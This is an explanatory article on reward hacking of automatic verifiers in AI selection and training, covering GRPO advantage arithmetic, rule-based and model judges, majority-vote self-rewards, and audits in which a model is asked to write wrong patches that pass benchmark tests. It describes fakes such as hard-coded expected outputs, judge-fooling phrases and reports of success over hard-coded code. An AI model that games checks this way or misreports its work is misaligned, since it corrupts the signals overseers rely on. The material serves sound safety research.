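# Reward Hacking of External Verifiers Used to Select or Train AI Systems

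## Verifiers, rewards and reward hacking

Many AI developers now use programs to judge their systems' work. These programs compare answers to mathematics problems with an answer key, run code against tests, or check formal proofs line by line. Developers can use the verdicts to choose which of several answers reaches a user, to choose which version of a system to keep after comparing several, or to adjust a model's parameters during training. In each case, the process favours any output that gets a good verdict, even if that output does not accomplish the task. Researchers call the result reward hacking.

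A verifier is a procedure that takes a task x and a candidate answer, program or system y, and returns a verdict or score r = V(x, y). In much current training, r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, groups verifiers by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers extract a final answer and compare it with a reference, using string rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra. Execution-based checkers run the response, for example by running a test suite on a program or checking a proof in the proof assistant Lean. Model-based verifiers are language models. Verifiers within each family can also differ in whether they always return the same verdict on the same input and, separately, in whether the system being judged can alter them.

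### Selection and training

Selection uses the verifier to choose among a model's outputs without changing the model. In the simplest version, best-of-n, a program draws n candidates from the model and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Evolutionary search repeats the selection over generations, each time keeping the best-scoring candidates, making altered copies and scoring those copies for the next round. The rule for which candidates survive is called the fitness function.

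Best-of-n can return only what the model already produces, but a larger n makes rare outputs more likely to appear among the candidates. Suppose that one response in a hundred is a fake that fools the verifier and outscores every honest response. A single draw returns a fake 1% of the time, while best-of-100 returns one about 63% of the time. If the verifier gives only a pass or fail, a fake can only tie with an honest pass, so the share of fakes among returned passes equals their share among all the responses the verifier would accept, regardless of n.

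Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a method can be unsafe even if it changes the model's behaviour only slightly. Under an established bound, best-of-n can shift the distribution of outputs by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a hundred draws the bound is about 3.6, yet a shift of that size was enough to raise the rate of the fake described above from 1% to 63%. The danger depends on how easily the model can produce outputs that the verifier scores wrongly.

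Training changes the model itself, which in this setting is called the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual cycle: the policy generates several candidate solutions to a question, the verifier marks each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make accepted solutions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The next cycle samples from the updated policy. Because the parameters change, reinforcing a fake solution also affects answers to later questions, whereas selecting one in a best-of-n draw affects only a single answer.

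### Verifiable rewards and the group-relative advantage

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using rewards from a programmatic check. *Tulu 3* (Lambert and colleagues, 2024), a published recipe for training open language models, introduced the name. It kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the learned model of human preferences with a checking function. A correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned none, and the objective subtracted a penalty as the policy drifted from its starting point. The training set had roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions containing a constraint that a program could check.

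The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI then made the approach popular. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called R1-Zero on rewards for correct final answers and correct formatting, without first teaching it from human-written reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same question. For R1-Zero each group held 16 responses. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

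A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

In a hypothetical group of eight attempts at a programming task, one program solves the problem and another contains only a table of the outputs that the tests expect, so it would fail on any other input. Both pass the tests, and the other six fail. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives both accepted programs 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each rejected one −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. *Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form for pass/fail rewards. If q is the accepted fraction of the group, a pass receives √((1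 − q)/q) and a failure receives −√(q/(1 − q)).

| Response | Number | Advantage when the fake passes | Advantage if the verifier had rejected the fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| Table of expected outputs | 1 | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| Failed attempts | 6 | −0.58 | −0.38 |

The exact figures depend on the convention used for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance gives about +1.62 and −0.54. Under either convention, the honest program and the fake receive the same advantage. GRPO also assigns that advantage to every token, the small unit of text in which a language model writes, so it does not distinguish the good parts of a response from the bad. Accepting the fake also lowers the honest program's advantage to +1.73, from the +2.65 it would have received under a sound verdict.

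The effect can be worse on a hard task. If the fake solution is the only one of eight attempts to pass, it receives an advantage of +2.65. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

### True reward, proxy reward and the gap between them

The true reward is the score an output would get if the verifier measured exactly what the designer intended. The proxy reward is the score the verifier actually gives. The table of expected outputs has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1, so it is a false positive, a wrong output that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a correct output that the verifier rejects.

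False negatives are common in mathematics, where the same answer can be written in many ways. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on a strong model's responses. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only about 86% of the correct answers. Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled which answers were correct, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 200.

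Whether a verdict counts as a false positive depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct answer that rests on faulty reasoning. Accepting this answer is right if the designer wanted a correct final answer, but it is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning.

Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward by means that do not achieve the intended task. Several formal definitions also require that the true reward fall as the proxy rises. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. In its example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms of equal worth, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns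 a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward and halves the true reward. Hackability means only that such a switch is possible, and it may never happen in a particular training run.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies the idea to pass/fail training by dividing all responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. The objective counts only total acceptance, so it doesn't distinguish correct responses from accepted errors. If acceptance rises from 50% to 70% while errors grow from a tenth to half of accepted responses, the reward rises even though correct responses fall from 45% to 35% of the total.

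However, the true reward can fall without reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives the example of a "proxy" that is simply the true reward with its sign reversed. Optimising it lowers the true reward, but it was never a reasonable stand-in for the goal, so the failure is better described as a bad choice of objective. Under the broader definition, hacking can also occur without a fall in true reward. Wahi reports a revision to a system's instructions that raised its pass rate with a language-model judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change, so the gain in score was spurious.

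Experiments can seldom compare the proxy reward with the true reward, because the true reward of an individual output is usually unknown. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where it can be calculated. A model had to cite the features of a request that led an access-control rule to allow or block it, and an exhaustive calculation over 124,416 possible requests established which features mattered. One deliberately weakened verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize unnecessary citations. After 150 steps of training with this verifier, the proxy reward was 0.940, but the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three determined the decision. Training on the exact reward from the same starting point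 raised the true reward to 0.871 on average, which suggests that the weakened verifier caused the decline. The weakened verifier did harm in all ten replication runs, though the amount varied, and the experiments used only small models, of about four billion parameters.

Before any training, the same team measured how often this verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, which they call selection error, and found a rate of 20.8%. These errors can make best-of-n select the worse candidate and can reverse the sign of an advantage in training.

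### Hacking, error and deception

Suppose a model writes a sorting routine that crashes on empty lists, but the routine passes because the tests include no empty list. The model has made an ordinary mistake and the verifier has produced a false positive, but nothing has yet exploited the gap in the tests. Hacking begins when selection or training favours such output for the score that the gap yields. Moya and colleagues use the word more broadly and call every accepted error a hack. That suits their analysis, because a lucky mistake earns the same reward as a practised trick, but "hack" then describes only the output and not how it came about.

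Reward hacking does not require deception, which means choosing an output in order to produce a false belief in someone else. Wahi observes that an optimiser need not represent the evaluator's defect, since keeping whatever scores well is enough. Best-of-n, for example, consists of a sampling loop and a comparison, neither of which involves an intention. Skalse and colleagues recall that artificial evolution produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation, apparently without anyone trying to mislead the experimenters.

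Reward hacking and deception can occur together. A language model may note in its written reasoning that the tests cover only three inputs, hard-code the outputs for those three, and then report that it has solved the general problem. The hard-coding is reward hacking, and the report is deceptive. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that shortcuts learned in training can generalise into deception. That is an empirical claim about particular models, and the definition of reward hacking does not settle it.

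### Why automatic checks replaced learned reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains against those predictions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists removing the need for human judgements and the additional training stage among the attractions of RLVR. Learned reward models had also proved easy to exploit. DeepSeek-AI kept them out of R1-Zero's training because, in its experience, they were susceptible to reward hacking at large scale and expensive to retrain. It still used them in the later R1 model for general helpfulness and safety, which rules could not assess. However, it confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

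Rule-based validation seemed much safer. The laboratory's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described it as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Gupta and Joshi found similar claims elsewhere, including in a survey which held that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. The developers of one training method also called exact answer matching unhackable.

There was some basis for this. The rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested accepted very few wrong answers, and when the same team trained a policy against a verifier that was a fine-tuned language model, the policy found ways to inflate its reward. But the comparison shows only that rules can be harder to exploit than learned judges. A low false positive rate on a model's ordinary answers is also weak evidence of how often a checker will accept wrong answers after thousands of updates that reward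 the model for whatever passes.

When Lambert and colleagues introduced RLVR, they had already reported what they called overoptimization. Average scores across their evaluations tended to drop when they loosened the penalty that kept the policy near its starting point. Such a drop could occur without any exploitation of the verifier if the policy lost unrelated skills as it specialised. However, they also reported overoptimization on the instruction-following prompts, where the program checked only whether a response met the stated constraint.

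## What makes a verifier deterministic and external

The automatic checks that replaced learned reward models usually have two advantages: they are deterministic, meaning the same answer always gets the same verdict, and external, meaning the model in training has no control over that verdict. These properties are separate, and a verifier can have both and still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of mathematics checkers, which found that one accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. That checker is deterministic because it accepts 12,346 in place of 12,345 every time, and external because the model it judges did not write it, does not run it and cannot alter it. A human examiner might mark the same answer more accurately, but might give it a different mark on a different day.

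### Determinism

A verifier's verdict can be written as V(x, y, s), where x is the task, y is the answer, and s is everything else that could influence the result. The verifier is deterministic if changing s never changes the verdict.

Time limits can make a verifier nondeterministic, since a program that must finish within two seconds may pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. Flaky tests can also give different results for the same code, for instance because they depend on a network connection or on the order in which parallel processes finish. If a harness runs candidates one after another in the same folder, a file left by one program may allow the next to pass. A language model judge normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so it may accept an answer on one run and reject it on the next.

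Engineers can remove much of this variation. They can count processor instructions instead of seconds, start each run in a fresh environment, and make the judge always choose its most probable token. They also need to keep the software version and settings constant. In the audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of the answers, so two laboratories that name the same library may be using quite different verifiers.

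Determinism makes a verifier easier to audit. A developer who doubts a verdict can rerun the check, find the line of code responsible, and confirm that a fix removed the error. Outsiders can reproduce a published score. However, once a policy finds an answer that a deterministic checker wrongly accepts, it receives the full reward every time it repeats that answer. By contrast, in one controlled experiment, a policy did not learn to exploit a false positive that occurred only half the time.

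Randomness is not a dependable defence, though. Suppose a flaky test passes a wrong program in one run out of ten, independently. A system that submits the program twenty times will get at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, while a deterministic test that rejected it once would reject it every time. The operator can also use repetition, by requiring a program to pass a majority of five runs, which the wrong program would do less than 1% of the time. Rerunning a deterministic check doesn't help in this way, because it repeats the same errors.

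*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) describes a method that trains a model to solve integrals and checks each solution numerically at sampled points. If the harness draws new points for every check, a wrong formula that agrees with the right one at some points may pass once and fail later. Reusing the same points lets anyone reproduce the verdict, but a formula that is right only at those points will always pass.

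### Externality

Whether a verifier is external depends on who wrote it, who runs it and who can alter it. An agent that writes its own tests can choose tests that its program already passes. An agent that runs someone else's tests can misreport the results. Even if a person wrote the tests and runs them, an agent that can edit the test files can tamper with the verifier by changing the expected outputs.

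Checks written by a model can be too strict as well as too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a language model wrote additional tests to repair weak test suites. These tests were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting the reference solution and so replacing false positives with false negatives.

A verifier that passes all three tests of control is still of little use unless it has information that the judged system lacks. Suppose a developer copies a policy, freezes the copy and runs it on a separate server as a judge. The policy cannot alter the judge, but the judge has the same knowledge and is likely to approve the policy's mistakes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, identifies this as a general weakness of systems whose generator and evaluator share weights. It cites a study in which rewards tied to a model's confidence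 were too high for wrong answers that the model was confident about.

| Verifier | Same verdict on the same input? | External to the judged system? | Information it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Yes, if the version and settings stay fixed | Yes, if the answer key comes from elsewhere | The correct answer, if the key is right |
| Unit tests | Usually, but timing, flaky tests and leftover state can interfere | Only if the system neither writes, runs nor edits them | The program's behaviour on the tested inputs |
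| Simulator | Yes, if the random seed, software and hardware stay fixed | Yes, if the system cannot change the code or settings | The consequences of an action under the simulator's assumptions |
| Proof checker | Yes, unless a time or memory limit decides the result | The checker is, but a model may write the formal statement | Whether the proof establishes that statement |
| Model judge | Often not, because of sampling | Yes, if others choose, run and protect it | The judge's knowledge, which may overlap with the system's |
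| Majority vote | No, because it depends on the other sampled answers | No, because the system supplies the answer key | Only how far the system's answers agree |
| Human rater | No, because raters vary | Yes, unless the system can influence the rater or the record | Human knowledge and judgement |

New information can come from a calculation as well as from an outside source. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A player has to search for a suitable expression but can check one with arithmetic alone. The model judged its own expressions, and those judgments served as the reward. The reward's accuracy dipped around step 200, which the team attributes to attempts to exploit the verifier, then recovered and settled above 0.5. The true reward rose throughout.

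This method is not external by the definition used here, because the verdict comes from the model being judged. The team classify it as external because checking is easier than generating. The result was also fragile, since the smaller model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts unless it had already had instruction training.

### Rules and model judges in mathematics

Huang and colleagues compared rule-based checkers with model judges that the policy could not write, run or alter. The rules' main fault was rejecting correct answers. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accept, fell to 78% on the hardest of four datasets. It was also lower for responses from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers take less predictable forms. Gupta and Joshi report that a later version of the study found recall of 35% to 58% on general-science questions.

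Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid verifier, which sent an answer to a model judge only if the rules had rejected it. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model either with the rules alone or with the hybrid. Its best average score over six mathematics benchmarks was 55.1 with the rules alone and 58.3 with a hybrid that used an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters.

The team then fine-tuned the judge to verify answers more accurately. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision (the share of its acceptances that were right) rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 iterations of training against the improved judge, the reward jumped well above what GPT-4o assigned to a sample of the policy's answers. Accuracy on the benchmarks fell, and training eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to output a single character such as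 "{" or long stretches of meaningless text, which the judge accepted as correct.

The team tested 13 such patterns on about 471 problems to see how widespread the weakness was. The most effective combination, a wrong answer with a claim to have checked it step by step, fooled one small mathematics model 77.9% of the time. Opening with an assurance that the answer was correct fooled the fine-tuned judge 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. But judges differed greatly. A general seven-billion-parameter model accepted at most 11.5% of the fakes for any of six representative patterns, and two judges that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning accepted at most 1.1%.

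Control over the verifier was therefore not enough to prevent hacking, since the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge purely through its own answers. The two judges that gave direct verdicts resisted hacking even though they were also trained models, so resistance does not require hand-written rules. A plausible explanation is that text in the response has more ways to sway a judge that reasons at length. Average accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict this weakness, as the fine-tuned judge was both more accurate and easier to exploit than the model it was fine-tuned from.

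### Majority votes as an answer key

In majority-vote training, the verifier is even less external. A program samples several answers to a question from the policy, finds the most common one and rewards every response that gives it. Developers write and run the program, but the reference answer comes from the policy and can change with each policy update.

He and colleagues worked out what such a reward does to the policy. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. If training optimised fully against one vote, the new probability would be

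p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1 and a starting probability of 0.40, three rounds give 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Under the team's theorem, the policy converges on the initial majority answer if that answer remains the majority and every update makes it more likely. Real training takes only part of each step, so it moves more slowly than these figures suggest.

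In their main experiment, the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with majority voting matched or exceeded training with correct answers on three competition benchmarks. Then the reward kept rising while its accuracy, meaning how often the vote agreed with the true reward, fell. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in one run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48, slightly worse than a coin toss, within about 260 steps.

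Rewards based on a majority vote can start out mostly correct even when most of the majority answers used as answer keys are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose two of eight responses share a wrong answer and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The vote wrongly rewards the two that agree and correctly gives the other six no reward. If training then makes all eight responses agree on that wrong answer, every reward is wrong, although the answer key has not changed.

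Changing the training settings affected the timing of collapse but rarely prevented it. Even with the most stable settings, collapse occurred after roughly 1,000 steps. Other rewards that the model derived from its own outputs failed in different ways. A reward for high total probability encouraged very short responses, because each extra token lowers that probability, while rewards for low average uncertainty encouraged repetition.

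Small datasets were an exception. Training on 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps did not cause collapse, while training on 512 or more did. In one run with 32 problems, nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, yet the model improved on two separate benchmarks. He and colleagues suggest that small datasets produce local changes that leave the model's wider abilities intact. Measurements of how far the policy moved fit this explanation but do not prove it. Self-generated rewards can help in short, narrow training but fail when developers try to scale them.

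### Adding a proof to the vote

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside check to majority voting. The policy generates eight responses to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. A separate pipeline translates the problem and candidate into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean. If the pipeline finds a proof, every response with the candidate answer earns a reward. If it doesn't, the candidate receives a small penalty, and the method redistributes reward among the other answers, favouring those with more support.

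The team trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and other tasks:

| Source of reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Model judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| Lean check, no reward after a failed proof | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
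| Lean check, redistributed reward after a failed proof | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

The full method roughly matched training with correct answers, but the proof requirement accounts for only part of the improvement over majority voting. On its own, it raised two models' averages by 0.84 and 1.81 points and slightly lowered the third's. Redistribution added between 0.67 and 1.92 points. Redistribution still depends on the outside check, because it applies only where the pipeline has failed to prove the majority answer.

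In another of the paper's comparisons, a variant that rewarded the majority answer even after a failed proof had averages 0.4 to 7.3 points below those of ordinary majority voting. Chen, Fu and colleagues conclude that rewarding an unproved majority is harmful. Under their published formula, however, the two methods give identical rewards, because both reward the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds. The gap must come from variation between runs or from an implementation difference that the formula omits. Either explanation makes a gap of a fraction of a point hard to interpret.

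### Reliability rankings and claims of unhackable checks

In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu rank sources of feedback by reliability. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, rank highest, followed by feedback from execution, such as test results, then learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence or consistency. The more reliable sources cover fewer tasks. They find that self-improvement has been strongest where systems could use the higher-ranked sources, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

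For the lowest level, the survey includes a study in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round restored progress.

The ranking applies to the checking component and may not hold for the whole pipeline. Proof checkers rank highest, but only 84.5% of the answers that the *JURY-RL* pipeline accepted were correct, since errors can enter when software translates a problem into Lean. The figure for the model judge in the same comparison was 75.9%. Simple rule-based checkers exceeded 99% in Huang and colleagues' tests, but those tests used different data and gave the checkers an answer key.

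Confusion between a component and its pipeline also weakens the claim that exact checks cannot be hacked. Gupta and Joshi trace the claim to the developers of PRIME, a method for training reasoning models, and to a survey in which Srivastava and Aggarwal (2026) state that verifiable rewards effectively eliminate reward hacking. The claim is reasonable in a narrow sense. A string comparison will not accept a different string, however persuasive the surrounding text, and the reward from rule-based checking stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout Huang and colleagues' training run.

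A deterministic verifier can still reward wrong answers. Exact comparison with an answer key rewards a wrong answer if the key contains it, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, were wrong. An exact check may also test too little. Gupta and Joshi describe a deterministic checker for logic puzzles that tested only whether a model had labelled the examples correctly. Models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule that generated them.

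He and colleagues also argue that an external verifier remains equally reliable as the model's outputs become more sophisticated. The rule-based checkers are a counterexample, since they rejected more correct answers from stronger models. A checker's error rate can change even when its code stays the same, because training changes the answers it judges.

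## What it costs to fake success

Reward hacking depends on how hard it is to pass a verifier without doing the task. Faking a pass may take repeated attempts, computing time or skill. Developers choosing a verifier usually think about how hard the task is to solve and how hard an answer is to check, but an easy check does not by itself make faking harder.

The AI researcher Jason Wei compared the effort of doing a task with the effort of checking it in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some claims take longer to check than to make. Anyone can invent a diet in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Developers can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance, such as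 by writing an answer key or a test suite. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

Wei breaks verifiability into five properties: agreement on what a good solution is, fast checks, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a graded score. Low noise, meaning a close correlation between the verdict and the quality of the solution, is the property closest to how hard success is to fake. But a verdict can correlate well with quality across ordinary answers even if one unusual wrong answer always passes. Wei's example of a website like Instagram has this weakness. A team of engineers needs years to build the site, and a layperson can quickly check that it works. But the layperson might also approve a mock-up that takes far less time to build and loses every photograph overnight.

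With factoring, by contrast, faking a solution takes exactly as much work as finding one. To check a claimed factorisation of a number N, a program confirms that both factors are greater than 1 and that their product is N, so any pair that passes is a real solution. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that the security of the internet depends on problems whose solutions take a split second to check but are practically impossible to find. Faking is this hard only if the check is complete. If the programmer forgets to exclude 1, a system can pass every time by submitting 1 and N, without factoring anything.

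The same post concludes that an unreliable AI system is acceptable where checking is far easier than generating. That is true of factoring, but unit tests are easy to run and many wrong programs can still pass them. This is because a test suite covers a limited number of inputs, while the specification usually covers every possible one.

### The share of passes that are fake

Suppose that each attempt at a task passes honestly with probability p and passes falsely with probability q. If a harness keeps drawing attempts until one passes, the probability that the pass is fake is

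q / (p + q)

If an attempt passes honestly with probability p and by faking with probability q, the share of passes that are fake is q / (p + q). With p = 0.2 and q = 0.01, this is 0.01 / 0.21, or about 5%. On a harder task with p = 0.002 and the same q, it is 0.01 / 0.012, or about 83%. An honest pass takes 1/p attempts on average, which is five on the easier task and 500 on the harder one. A fake takes 1/q, or 100, on both, so most passes on the harder task are fake. If the task is impossible, p is zero and every pass is fake, which is why some researchers build benchmarks from impossible tasks.

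The value q = 0.01 assumes a strong verifier. If a verifier accepts all correct answers and rejects a fraction s of wrong ones, then q = (1 − p)(1 − s). At p = 0.2, it must reject almost 99% of wrong answers for q to be 0.01. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), a study of how to choose among sampled programs, includes artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of incorrect programs. At p = 0.2, fakes would make up 75%, 67% and 50% of the answers such verifiers accept, respectively.

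False negatives also increase the share of fakes. If the verifier in the 5% example started rejecting half of all correct answers, p would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and the share would rise to about 9%.

### Why more tests may not help

In a simple model where a wrong program has a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, a developer can make success as hard to fake as they like by adding tests. A wrong program passes all ten tests in a suite with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of 1,000 wrong programs passes is then 1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. Ten more tests would cut that chance to about 0.1%.

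Real tests are not independent, because the people who write them tend to overlook the same things throughout a suite. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two such weaknesses in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix reported bugs in open-source Python projects. Some tests never run part of the code the fix affects, and others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the harness also runs only the test files the developers changed along with their own fix, so a patch that breaks something elsewhere can pass.

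Suppose that 1% of wrong programs fail only on dates before 1970, and that every test uses a later date. Those programs pass every test. If the other 99% pass each test just under half the time, each test still rejects half of all wrong programs, as before. But the chance that a wrong program passes all ten tests rises from about 0.1% to 1.1%, so a thousand candidates would almost certainly include a wrong program that passes them all. Ten more tests on later dates would hardly change that.

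Faking success also takes less effort per task if the same fake works on many tasks. An exploit that takes 1,000 attempts to find and then works on 500 tasks averages two attempts per task. A program that fails on old dates can fake success only on the task it was written for, whereas a fault in the software that extracts answers can affect every task the software grades.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) measured how many queries it takes to find an exploit, as part of a study of fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program unusual inputs to expose its faults. Ray planted bugs in small verifiers, including a mathematics checker that accepted a response if the first number anywhere in it was correct. A search then tried responses from a fixed pool of templates, with only the rewards as feedback. It found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials against the mathematics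 checker, and in 98 of 100 against a checker of requests to external tools. Within four queries it succeeded in every trial. Rewording the fake responses left the success rate about as high. Because Ray chose both the bugs and the templates, these numbers are not estimates for verifiers in real use, but they do show that finding an exploit can take very little search.

### Attacks on coding benchmarks

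Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured the cost of faking success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench for their quality. Rajan instructed the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect patches that would pass a task's tests, then ran the patches in the benchmark's harness. In one round, the model produced a passing patch for 9 of 49 sampled tasks (18.4%). Two more rounds, with logs of its failed attempts, raised the total to 14 tasks (28.6%). The audit cost $6.04 in model fees, or about 43 cents for each of the 14 tasks.

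A later version of the paper reported a lower rate. Rajan compared the passing patches with the fixes the projects' developers had accepted, and found that on three of the 14 tasks, the attacker had passed only by reproducing the real fix. Excluding those tasks left 11, or 22.4%. A patch that differs from the accepted fix may still be valid. When Rajan counted only patches that behaved differently on an input described in the bug report, the rate fell to 8.2%. The sample covered only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

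Wrong patches can also pass tests without a deliberate attack. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* rejected about a fifth of the submitted patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). Some of those rejections may be mistakes. Before the main evaluation, the team revised or removed new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the developers' own fix.

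Rajan later used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to attack four benchmarks released in 2026, including *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. The attacker generally had two attempts per task, one with only the information a model under evaluation would receive and one in which it could also read the tests. An attack counted only if the result failed an additional check that the reference solution passed.

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks with a confirmed fake |
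|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 |

One fake on SWE-Bench Pro V2 replaced a program for rewriting database queries with a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The three successful fakes on the two Terminal-Bench releases all required an attacker that had read the verifier, so hiding the tests made faking harder there. Models judged which passing results were wrong, without any human labelling.

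These rates show how often fakes can pass the tests when someone asks for them. Models asked to solve the tasks produced far fewer. Rajan confirmed that 12 (0.9%) of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE 1.1 were wrong, although the method could have missed others.

### The cost of repair

Rajan's first version also reported a cheap way to repair weak tasks. A model wrote extra tests for 11 such tasks, a harness discarded any test that the accepted fix failed, and a model judge decided whether the remaining tests would block the fakes. The judge rated 9 of the 11 tasks as repaired, and the process cost $3.60.

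Running the tests gave a much worse result. Only eight of the 11 tasks had been hackable to begin with, and execution confirmed two repairs. A software fault had also given the test writer the wrong fakes to block, so this result is a poor measure of the method. But an earlier run with the right fakes and no discarding step did no better. The judge counted seven repairs, and execution confirmed one. Across all the runs, execution could check 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked a fake, and 31 were correct. The repair's apparent success came largely from the judge's false positives.

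Repairing a whole benchmark takes much more work. Building SWE-Bench Pro V2 meant repairing or removing 480 of the 731 original tasks, using model audits and reviews by engineers. Rajan puts the effort at 404 hours. The 23 fakes in the table come from the repaired version.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after an audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the tasks it examined. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, OpenAI chose 138 tasks on which models performed inconsistently and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. Some tests required a particular implementation, and others checked for requirements that the task description did not mention. These faults mainly cause false negatives, the opposite of the error that Rajan measured. But they also lower p, and a hidden requirement can make an honest pass so unlikely that most of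 the remaining passes are fakes.

### The limits of resampling

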